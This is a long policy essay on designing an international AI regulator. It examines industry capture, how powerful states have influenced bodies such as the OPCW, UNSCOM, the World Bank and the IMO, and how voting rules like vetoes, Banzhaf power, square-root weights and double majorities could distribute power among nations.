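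In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a testing body funded mostly by the industry, because testing needs expensive computing and well-paid specialists. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would initially consult developers about the tests, but later write secret ones of its own. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis hopes the body would lead to shared international standards.

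The plan has some sensible protections. Secret tests would stop developers from training their models to pass, and an exemption for less capable models would spare startups and universities. But the companies would pay their own examiner. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated. They also doubt that allied governments would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of world standards.

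Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to launch a standards body without the government oversight in Hassabis's plan, because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support in the Trump administration (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, has also warned that companies could use safety concerns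 to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Gomez has a commercial interest too, and companies can sincerely support rules that also help them. But if a world regulator later copied standards from a private body set up by three developers, it could adopt the developers' bias without any of them lobbying it.

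### Remedies for each channel

Different kinds of influence need different remedies, and some would be harder to apply in a world body than in a national agency.

| How companies gain influence | Remedy | Difficulty in a world body |
|---|---|---|
| They pay for the regulator | Public funding | Large states could withhold their contributions |
| They know more about the models | In-house testers with guaranteed access | Developers can offer much higher pay |
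| Officials hope to work for them later | A cooling-off period before officials may join a company | National courts would have to enforce it |
| They dominate consultations | Seats and travel money for critics and smaller rivals | Governments may choose friendly groups |
| They join national delegations | A public record of each delegate's employer and funding | Governments choose their own delegates |

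Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but want neutral funders to pay for the work of defining "safe". Companies would commit to several years of funding and access in advance, so a developer that disliked a result could not quietly withdraw either. The proposal also reserves seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, and aims to make testing a stable career so that staff do not use it as a route to a job at an AI laboratory.

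Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, calls for a world organisation in which the main AI firms would hold open seats, so that outsiders could see their lobbying, and governments would keep a veto over its basic ethical standards. The shipping case partly supports this idea, since a company speaking under its own name is easier to watch than one speaking for the Marshall Islands. But open seats would help only if companies also had to leave the national delegations, where they could otherwise keep lobbying out of sight.

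Public funding is probably the most important of these remedies, because a regulator that needs the industry's money will struggle to hire its own testers or publish results that embarrass its funders. A world regulator's public funding would come from member states, and the largest contributors would probably include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

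## Can powerful states bend an international body to their will?

Public money would make a world regulator less dependent on AI companies, but more dependent on the governments that pay the most. A powerful government can also get more than its votes allow by rewarding poorer members with aid, threatening their trade, getting friendly officials into senior posts, or using the body's inspectors to spy. Outsiders rarely see any of this, but economists have found a way to measure the effect of aid.

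### Aid for members of the Security Council

Ten of the Security Council's 15 seats rotate among countries that serve for two years. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they have to win over at least four of the others.

In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) tested whether developing countries received more aid while they held a rotating seat. They compared each country's aid in those years with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide changes in aid. Between 1946 and 2001, a seat raised a country's American aid by 59% on average. Aid from UN agencies, measured from 1960, rose by 8%, which could easily be chance.

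Security Council members received most of their extra aid in years when their votes mattered more. Kuziemko and Werker judged this by ranking the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. In the years with the least coverage, members got almost no extra American aid. In the years with the most, their American aid rose by nearly 170% and their UN aid by 53%. For a typical developing country, this meant about $45 million more from the United States and $8 million more from the UN, at 1990s prices. The UN increase came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, whose heads had all been American since 1947.

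The rotating seats on the Security Council provide something close to a natural experiment on whether a seat brings a country more aid. The seats are not assigned at random, since Brazil and Japan serve far more often than Laos. But members have to leave after two years, and countries that campaign for a seat years ahead can't know whether a crisis will break out during their term. Angola and Cameroon did not know in advance that they would be members when the United States sought the Council's approval to invade Iraq in 2003. American aid rose in the year a country was elected and fell back once its term was over. This suggests that the seat did more than draw attention to the country's poverty, because in that case the extra aid would probably have continued after the term.

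By the usual statistical standard, the average increase of 59% could be anything from zero to about 150%, although the increase in busy years is clearer. The study is good evidence that the United States paid more when votes were valuable, but it can't show that the money changed any votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and governments tend to withdraw resolutions they expect to lose, as happened over Iraq in 2003. Aid can also work as a threat. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

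Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development Aid and International Politics*, found a similar pattern at the World Bank. Among 157 countries between 1970 and 2004, rotating members of the Council received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. In a companion paper, the three economists found that members were also more likely to get a loan programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and found some evidence that the conditions were easier. The United States has the largest share of the votes at both institutions.

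Washington may reward allies and less friendly countries differently for their votes. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* covers UN Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015. Allies that voted with the United States tended to get aid directly, while less friendly countries that did so tended to get IMF loans, which American voters are less likely to notice.

Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2010) found that political influence made World Bank projects worse only in countries whose economies were already vulnerable, so borrowers don't necessarily suffer. Countries that needed the money more but had no seat on the Council may lose out.

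### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first head in 1997. In May 2000 the member states unanimously gave him a second term, which would have lasted until May 2005.

By early 2002 the American government wanted Bustani removed as head of the OPCW. It accused him of mismanaging money, damaging staff morale and pushing the organisation into work outside its remit, such as weapons inspections in Iraq. Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, reports that an American official called Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy the last straw. Bustani thought the real reason was his independence. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*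 (2002), he said that he had refused to give one member state copies of every inspection report and had insisted on equal access for inspectors in all countries.

The United States first approached Brazil privately, then asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two thirds of the whole council. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The 48 were a third of the 145 members, and the council's rule would have required 97 votes.

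Money may have affected the result. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget and still owed about €6 million for that year. An OPCW official cited by Brugger said the Americans had implicitly threatened to withhold that money if Bustani stayed.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003, the judges ruled in *Judgment No. 2232* that his dismissal was unlawful. They called the reasons for it "extremely vague" and said he should have had a chance to defend himself before an independent body. They awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in further damages, but made no finding on the alleged threat to withhold money. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and by then a new head had been running the OPCW for about a year.

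### Spying through weapons inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it staff and equipment. In 1996 it began radioing pictures from cameras at distant Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office.

Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi army communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know.

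Gellman relied on government documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM at the time, doubted the story because Iraqi agents regularly took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. The American government would not confirm or deny the story. It had already admitted to another eavesdropping operation, meant to uncover hidden weapons, which UNSCOM's leaders did know about.

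Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now it had better evidence. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq would not let them return. Even so, UNSCOM had achieved a great deal. An expert panel concluded that Iraq had lost most of its banned weapons programmes (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*).

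According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees and that intelligence pass only from governments to inspectors. The UN set up a successor to UNSCOM along these lines and paid for it with Iraqi oil revenue, so no donor could threaten to cut its budget. Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and left just before the American-led invasion of March 2003.

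### The World Bank's "Doing Business" rankings

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their laws made it to run a company. In 2017, a draft put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about China's ranking, and the bank needed the country's support for a plan to raise more capital from its members. Staff then changed some of the data, and the published report put China 78th.

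Bank employees reported irregularities internally in 2020, and the bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 WilmerHale reported that Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive in 2017, had put pressure on the team that wrote the report, as had one of her advisers and staff in the office of Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president. It also found improper changes to the 2020 edition, including to Saudi Arabia's data. Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, denied wrongdoing. The IMF's board kept her in office because it thought the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The World Bank stopped publishing the report.

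According to WilmerHale, the World Bank's leaders knew what China wanted and had their own reasons to provide it, so China did not have to threaten anyone. Such influence is harder to detect than vote buying because there may be no deal to find.

### The shipping vote

In April 2025 members of the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for a draft plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a set limit. A few days before the October meeting where they were due to adopt it, three US cabinet members threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, extra port fees and sanctions on officials. The threats included measures against countries with large ship registries, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, according to Blueconomy's *Shipping, l'Imo rinvia ancora la tassa globale sulle emissioni delle navi*, which cites the Financial Times.

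On 17 October the members voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi proposal to adjourn for a year. Adoption would have required two thirds of the votes, but a simple majority was enough for a delay. Some governments had their own objections to the plan, so it is unclear from the result how many gave in to threats. Still, 63 states had supported the plan in April, and only 49 voted against the delay.

According to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026), the plan survived talks in early September 2026 largely intact, although the United States and several oil producers tried to weaken it. By late November, however, several delegations were arguing that the existing treaty on ship pollution did not allow compulsory payments. The IMO had reserved 4 December for a vote, but on the first morning of that week's meeting it gave the day to ordinary committee business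 instead (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026).

Members will now negotiate a new text in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. The new version may start more gradually and raise less money for countries vulnerable to climate change. *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* (Arab News) reports that Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, has threatened to go to international courts.

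Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, told reporters that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work on detailed rules harder. But most countries supported the core of the plan and a handful prevented agreement, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The United States has one of the IMO's 176 votes and no veto, but it and its allies have delayed the plan twice.

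### Tenure, money, ballots and staff

Bustani's fixed term did not protect him from removal, because the chemical weapons treaty had no rules on how to dismiss him. The Administrative Tribunal's judges reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if member states could remove a head whenever they liked. A treaty for an AI regulator could list the grounds for dismissal and require an independent hearing before any vote. It could also limit the head to a single term, so that nobody had to please governments to be reappointed. MIRI's draft treaty allows a second term, which either the United States or China could block.

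How a body is funded also affects how easily powerful states can influence it. Members owe assessed contributions under an agreed formula, but donors can stop voluntary contributions or reserve them for projects they like. UNICEF, which depends on voluntary contributions, was the UN agency where Kuziemko and Werker found the clearest link between aid and Council seats. Assessed contributions are safer, but the United States could still refuse to pay those it owed the OPCW.

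The OPCW was also short of money already. According to the State Department, it could carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year, so €6 million was a serious loss. Bustani urged the members to accept that loss to keep the organization independent, and they could have split it among themselves. A treaty could cap each member's share of the budget at, say, 10% and require a reserve large enough to cover a year without the largest payer. The other members would then have to pay more.

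The OPCW dismissed Bustani by roll call (OPCW 2002), so the Americans could see who had supported them. A secret ballot makes bribes and threats less reliable, because nobody can check whether a country voted as it promised. But it also stops citizens from checking how their own government voted. Secret ballots probably suit decisions about people, such as whether to dismiss a director, better than decisions about rules.

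UNSCOM was vulnerable because some of its technicians really worked for a government. Employing them directly would have reduced that risk, but World Bank staff altered the *Doing Business* data even though the bank employed them. Other employees exposed the changes, so a regulator also needs to protect staff who report their superiors.

### The realist reply

Realists think international bodies mostly reflect the balance of power between states. They would warn that a body that ignores powerful states will lose them as members, and that its independence will then matter little. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and by the end of 1937 Japan, Germany and Italy had all left or announced that they would leave. The founders of the UN gave the great powers a veto partly to keep them in the organization.

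The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that powerful states accept less formal say than they could demand because they expect to get their way informally when it matters most to them. If so, safeguards that blocked this informal influence might lead them to leave.

The OPCW's later history gives the realists some support. The United States remained a member, and in 2023 it destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons under OPCW inspection. Bustani's removal may have had nothing to do with this, and nobody knows whether his successors avoided disputes he would have pursued. The shipping case is less favourable to the realists. IMO members have twice delayed their decision in the hope of agreement, but the United States still opposes compulsory payments.

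### A regulator for two AI powers

The realist argument is stronger for AI than for chemical weapons, because a world regulator would lose authority over much of the AI industry if either the United States or China left.

The two powers could also offer other members more than aid. Most countries need advanced chips, cloud services or access to the best models, and rich countries need them as much as poor ones. An American official could hold up a shipment of chips to influence a country's vote at the regulator without mentioning the vote. Rivalry between the two powers would do little to protect a small country that depended on one of them and had to vote where both could see.

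Inspections would be especially vulnerable. An inspector in a data centre might learn how to copy a company's model or find out about military work. Many of the people with the right skills work in the two countries under inspection, so a new regulator would be tempted to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did. Refusing all help from intelligence agencies would be unwise, since they have given nuclear inspectors useful information about Iran, but the regulator could accept their information without giving any back.

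Safety tests could go wrong in the same way as the *Doing Business* rankings. If the regulator were asking Beijing for money while it tested a Chinese model, its managers would know which result would be unwelcome. As a precaution, laboratories in several countries could run the same tests and publish their results separately. Anyone who wanted to change a score quietly would then have to persuade every laboratory.

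Safeguards like these can protect a regulator's findings better than its decisions. A treaty can give inspectors secure jobs and require them to publish what they find, but it can't make the United States or China obey a rule it is determined to reject. The UN inspectors who returned to Iraq in 2002 could not prevent the invasion, but governments that doubted the case for war could use the inspectors' reports to oppose it.

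## How votes could be shared among nations

A world regulator would be unfair if a few countries could outvote or block all the others, even if it had honest inspectors and a secure budget. Each government wants a voting rule that lets it pass the measures it needs and block the ones it fears. No rule can give every government both powers, because each extra power to block makes it harder for the others to pass anything. Existing international bodies have tried many compromises between these powers.

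### Unanimity

Under unanimity, no state, however small, has to accept a rule it voted against. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds this rule mostly in small organisations and in those that deal with security. States join more readily because other members can't exploit them, and they tend to comply with what they have agreed to. However, decisions take a long time.

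A large membership makes unanimous agreement unlikely even when each state is very likely to accept. If each state independently has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, there is a 98% chance that two states will both accept it, but only about a 14% chance that all 193 UN members will. The two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty might therefore be able to decide by consensus, but a council of all states probably couldn't.

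Unanimity also protects a member that has done wrong. In October 1931, after Japanese troops had moved into Manchuria, the Council of the League of Nations voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw them. Japan cast the only vote against, which was enough to defeat the resolution. A treaty on AI could stop an accused state from voting on its own case. The UN Charter has a rule like this for the peaceful settlement of disputes, but the Security Council has mostly ignored it.

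### One state, one vote

Most UN agencies decide by majority and give each state one vote, which protects small countries. Barbados has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States, and it can join other small states to form a majority.

If each nation has one vote, a large majority may represent a small share of the world's people. The UN General Assembly needs two thirds of the votes cast for important decisions, or 129 if every member votes. The 129 least populous members together have less than a tenth of the world's population. They also have hardly any of its frontier AI developers, so they could ban a technology and lose little at first, or demand access to models that other countries had paid for.

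Giving each country one vote is workable in the UN General Assembly because most of its resolutions are only recommendations. If they were binding, large countries would have a strong reason to leave or to buy the votes of small ones.

### Vetoes and voting power

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, began in 1958 with six members. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Luxembourg had 6% of the votes and 0.2% of the population, but it could never change the result on a proposal from the Commission. Such a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so the votes they cast in favour came to either at least 12, which was enough without Luxembourg, or at most 10, which was too few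 even with it.

Voting power is how often a member's vote decides the outcome. The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way to measure it in the 1960s. The method counts the possible coalitions of yes voters in which a member is decisive, meaning that the proposal passes with that member and fails without it. This number is the member's Banzhaf count, and for Luxembourg it was zero.

A Security Council resolution on matters of substance needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. A resolution can still pass if a permanent member abstains, but if we ignore abstentions and count every vote as a yes or a no, a winning coalition must include all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 848 such coalitions, and each permanent member is decisive in all of them.

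On the UN Security Council, an elected member's vote is decisive only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote in favor, which can happen in 84 ways. A permanent member's vote is decisive in 848 ways, so it has about ten times the voting power of an elected member, although each has one vote.

The veto protects great powers from orders they would resist by force, but it also makes action difficult. The Security Council's fifteen members can form 32,768 coalitions, and only 848 of them (2.6%) can pass a resolution. Under a simple majority rule, half of all coalitions could.

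Giving more countries a veto would make the Council more representative but even less able to act. If one of the ten elected seats became a permanent seat with a veto, perhaps for India, the number of combinations of members that could pass a resolution would fall from 848 to 466. A world AI regulator that gave vetoes to the United States, China, the EU and India would have the same difficulty.

The Banzhaf count measures voting power under the rules alone, without accounting for politics. It assumes that every coalition is equally likely, although Russia and China often vote together, as do Britain and France. It also leaves out the aid and threats that countries use to influence votes. The count is still useful to a country deciding whether to sign a treaty, because a country with no voting power on paper has to rely entirely on persuasion.

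Changing what happens when members can't agree can reduce the harm of a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but they would return after a formal complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned although Russia and China objected. An AI treaty could likewise keep a suspended training run on hold until members vote to resume it. A veto would then favour caution, though a state could also use it to keep a rival's developer shut down.

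### Votes by money

The International Monetary Fund gives each member a small number of basic votes, plus more votes based on its quota, which is roughly its financial stake in the fund. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes. Changes to quotas and amendments to the fund's founding treaty need 85%, and the other members together have only about 83.5%, so the United States can block either on its own. Amendments originally needed 80%, but the members raised the threshold in 1978, when the American share had fallen to about 20%, and so preserved the veto.

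Weighted voting of this kind protects the countries that put up the money. Rich countries would be unlikely to lend through a fund if the borrowers could outvote them. But weighted voting can also leave the countries most affected by the fund's conditions with little say in them. In December 2010, the fund's governors approved a reform that gave more votes to China and other emerging economies. It took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress did not approve it until the end of 2015.

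The argument for weighting votes by money is weaker for an AI regulator, which would not lend money. Weighting them by computing power would be a closer equivalent, since the countries with the data centres would bear most of the cost of the rules. The United States would then have about 75% of the votes and China 15%, based on the UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers. The United States could pass any decision alone, even if a two-thirds majority were required. Countries could also gain votes by building more of the machines the regulator was supposed to restrain.

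### Votes by population

Giving countries votes in proportion to their population treats people equally, rather than states. This protects the inhabitants of large countries, who have little say when India and Iceland each have one vote. But the seven most populous countries have just over half of the world's people, so together they could pass anything that needed a simple majority. India and China alone would have about 35% of the votes, enough to block anything that needed two thirds.

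The British geneticist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that giving countries votes in proportion to their population gives large countries too much power. One person's vote decides a national election only if everyone else splits evenly, and in his model people vote independently, as if each tossed a fair coin. A hundred coins land exactly half heads about 8% of the time, and ten thousand coins about 0.8% of the time, so a tie is only ten times less likely with a hundred times as many voters.

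In a country with *N* voters, each voter's chance of being decisive is about √(2/(π*N*)), so it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. India has about 3,700 times as many people as Iceland. If everyone voted, an Icelander would decide the national result about once in 780 elections and an Indian about once in 48,000, so the Icelander would be decisive about 61 times as often.

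A citizen's influence on a world body is the chance of deciding the national vote multiplied by the chance that the country decides the world vote. To give an Indian and an Icelander equal influence, India needs 61 times Iceland's voting power, although its population is about 3,700 times larger. If votes were proportional to the square root of population, India would have roughly 5% of the votes in a body of all UN members, compared with about 18% if they were proportional to population. The American share would be roughly 2% instead of about 4%.

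The rule has had some political support. In 2007 the Polish government demanded square-root votes in the EU, with the slogan "square root or death", but the other governments refused. Two scholars in Kraków, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, had worked out that the EU should combine square-root weights with a threshold of about 62%. Each country's voting power would then closely match its share of the votes, which would avoid the problem Luxembourg had.

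The model's weak point is its assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. Real voters watch the same news and follow the same parties, so large elections end in near-ties much less often than the model predicts. If the share of voters in favour is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, each voter's chance of being decisive is roughly one in *N*, and India should have the full 3,700 times as many votes. In 2004, the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues compared the model with American and European elections and found that its square-root pattern did not fit. Square-root votes may still be a good compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally, but Penrose's mathematics does not prove that they are fair.

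### Double majorities and separate chambers

The EU counts both states and people. For its governments to pass most proposals from the Commission, at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. This prevents either a group of small states or a few large ones from passing a rule alone. The treaty also requires a blocking minority to include at least four states, so that three large countries can't block a proposal by themselves.

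On a world scale, the same double majority would need 107 countries with about 5.3 billion people. India and China together would have almost enough people to block a decision, and could easily find two more countries to satisfy the four-state rule. The United States could not come close to blocking one alone, so it would probably refuse to join.

A double majority protects only the groups it counts. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the first rule, from 1987, let two thirds of the parties speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical if they accounted for at least half of its consumption. This gave the United States and Europe great influence. In 1990 the parties replaced this rule with a two-thirds majority that must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. Changes made this way bind even the parties that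 voted against them. In practice the parties have worked by consensus, but each group negotiates knowing that the other can't outvote it.

The International Seabed Authority goes further. Its 36-member Council has four voting groups, called chambers. Three chambers have four members each: the main consumers of the metals found on the seabed, the main investors in mining there, and the main exporters of the same metals mined on land. The developing countries on the Council form the fourth. Most substantive decisions need two thirds of the votes and fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them, so three exporting countries can defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support.

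For mining applications, the rule works in reverse. If the authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council has to approve it unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it, so two of the four investing countries could save a plan that everyone else wanted to reject. The mining rules need consensus, which is one reason the authority has taken so long to agree on them.

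Chambers would suit AI in some ways, because countries' interests divide fairly clearly. One chamber could represent countries with frontier developers and another the countries that mainly use their products. The first chamber might have only two members, the United States and China, so the details of the voting would matter a great deal. If a rule needed majority support in each chamber, as under the Montreal Protocol, either country could block it alone. If a rule failed only when a majority in a chamber opposed it, as at the Seabed Authority, the two would have to object together. Neither could then protect its own companies by itself, though they could still agree to protect each other's.

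### The votes in Forethought's plan

In the coalition plan described earlier, members would buy equity in a joint project to build AGI, and their votes would follow their equity. Forethought gives the United States 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries that have stopped training their own frontier models. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23%, but companies get no votes.

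If governments hold all the equity and vote with all of it, the United States alone decides ordinary matters, which need only a simple majority. Every other member has a Banzhaf count of zero on these matters, meaning its vote can never change the result. The plan therefore leaves Britain and Japan in the position Luxembourg had on the EEC Council in 1958.

Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and setting limits on the values it learns. They need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States has 52% of the votes, so it can block a major decision but can't pass one alone. With all eight other founders it has 67%, which is just enough. If one of them refused, the United States would probably need votes from outside the founding group.

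Some important decisions seem to count as ordinary. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ operations, and the project could change that limit. The list of major decisions includes neither approving these runs nor changing the limit, so the United States could apparently decide by itself who else may train a large model.

The calculation changes if some of the equity carries no votes. Companies might buy the 23%, or it might stay unsold for years because the plan offers it in stages. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership.

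| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Does the United States reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the nine founders' equity | 77.6% | Yes |

In the last two cases, the requirement for six founders would be the only restraint on the United States, but a strong one. When only the founders vote, the United States needs the support of at least five of the other eight, so 93 of the 512 possible coalitions win. The United States is decisive in all 93, and each other founder is decisive in 35. It therefore has less than three times the voting power of each other founder, despite having about 28 times as many votes as their average.

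But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision and leaves out the founders' agreement. This is probably an oversight, but if governments signed it unchanged, the United States could start with complete control over the project's major decisions.

### Intelsat's votes

The plan takes its voting system from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that members' votes depended on how much they used the network. The first estimates of use were based on telephone traffic and included long-distance domestic calls, which favoured the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would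 never fall below 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed support from at least some European countries. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

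In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. This suggests that the United States preferred to negotiate even when it had the votes to win, perhaps because it wanted the network to improve its standing abroad. That is encouraging for a coalition on AGI, but it is only one case. A government that believed its security depended on AGI might be much less patient than one that wanted to broadcast television.

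### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai, has a much simpler rule. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, its Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the support of two thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must attend. The threshold is based on the number of members, not their money or population, so China's vote appears to carry the same weight as Togo's.

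If all 38 founding members ratify the agreement, 26 must attend a meeting, and 18 of those could pass a decision over the objections of the other eight. Fewer than half of the members could therefore decide for everyone. If all 38 attended and voted, 26 would have to agree, so 13 could block a decision.

An outvoted country would not lose much at present. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Xinhua reports that membership will place no unnecessary limits on a country's AI development. Equal votes are easy to offer in a body that can't give orders. If the members later wanted WAICO to inspect data centres, China would have much more to lose from having one vote in 38.

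### Autocracies and their peoples

Every rule that bases votes on population assumes that governments represent their people. In Penrose's terms, a citizen of a dictatorship has no chance of deciding the national vote, so extra votes for the country only give its ruler more power. The framers of the American constitution created a similar injustice in 1787 when they counted three fifths of the enslaved population in distributing seats in the House of Representatives. This gave slaveholding states more seats, even though enslaved people could not vote.

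Denying autocracies any vote would be hard to defend as fair, because the rules would still bind their people, who already have no say at home. It would also be impractical, because China's government is unlikely to admit inspectors from a body in which it has no vote.

A double majority allows a compromise in which every state could count equally in the vote of states, but only governments chosen in free elections could add their populations to the population count. China would have one vote among 193, but its government could not also vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who had not elected it. The Chinese government might well reject this as an insult, and someone would have to judge which elections were free. The African Union avoids part of that problem by suspending governments that take power in coups, which are fairly easy to recognise, but its rule lets long-established autocrats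 keep their seats.

A regulator with a narrow safety mandate should probably let autocracies vote as states and avoid allocating votes by population. The case for excluding autocracies is stronger if the regulator decides what values an AGI should have, because that decision could shape how billions of people are allowed to live.

### An elected world assembly

People could also elect their own representatives to a world body instead of leaving the votes to their governments. The European Parliament is the most developed example. Its predecessor opened in 1952 with delegates from national parliaments, and voters first elected its members directly in 1979. In 1993, it began to share full lawmaking power with governments in some areas.

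The European Parliament allocates seats as a compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally. Germany has 96 seats, or one for about 870,000 inhabitants, and Malta has six, or one for about 95,000. If a world assembly of ordinary size allocated seats strictly by population, Malta and Barbados would have none. Guaranteeing every country a minimum number of seats would make the assembly very large or take many seats from India and China.

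Elected members might divide by opinion rather than nationality. A Kenyan and a German who both wanted strict rules on AI could vote together against colleagues from their own countries, which would make it harder for one government to control a bloc of votes. The European Parliament works largely through political groups of this kind. But all its members come from countries with competitive elections, and a delegation from China or Saudi Arabia would presumably vote as its government wished.

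The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has a cheaper arrangement in which members of national parliaments make up its Parliamentary Assembly. Each delegation must reflect the balance of parties at home, so opposition politicians take part. The assembly can refuse a delegation, as it refused Azerbaijan's in January 2024. It makes no laws, but it elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights from lists of candidates that governments submit.

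An AI regulator could have an assembly that chooses the judges of an appeals court and questions the head of the agency in public. Governments would still vote on the rules, and specialists would run the tests. This would give ordinary people much less influence than a world parliament would, but governments could set it up in a few years instead of several decades.

### Fixed and changing weights

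Any voting rule the members choose can become outdated as the world changes. The five permanent members of the Security Council are still those of 1945, and India, now the most populous country, has no permanent seat. The UN has enlarged the Council only once, in 1965, when it added four elected seats. All five permanent members must approve any further change, and they have little reason to give up their advantage.

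The IMF reviews its quotas regularly, but the countries that would lose votes can help block the result. In the latest review, completed in December 2023, members agreed to raise every quota by half, which left their relative shares unchanged. China has about 6% of the votes, close to Japan's share, although its economy is more than four times the size of Japan's.

An automatic formula works better if members can't easily manipulate the figures. The EU updates its population count every year without a new political bargain. Population is a fairly good measure because it changes slowly and governments can do little to inflate it. Shares of computing power could change greatly in two or three years, and countries might hide or exaggerate their data centres, depending on what the formula rewarded.

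A treaty can also set a date to negotiate again. Intelsat's founders accepted American control in 1964 on the understanding that they would replace the agreement later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40% and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. The United States accepted this loss of influence, which it had expected.

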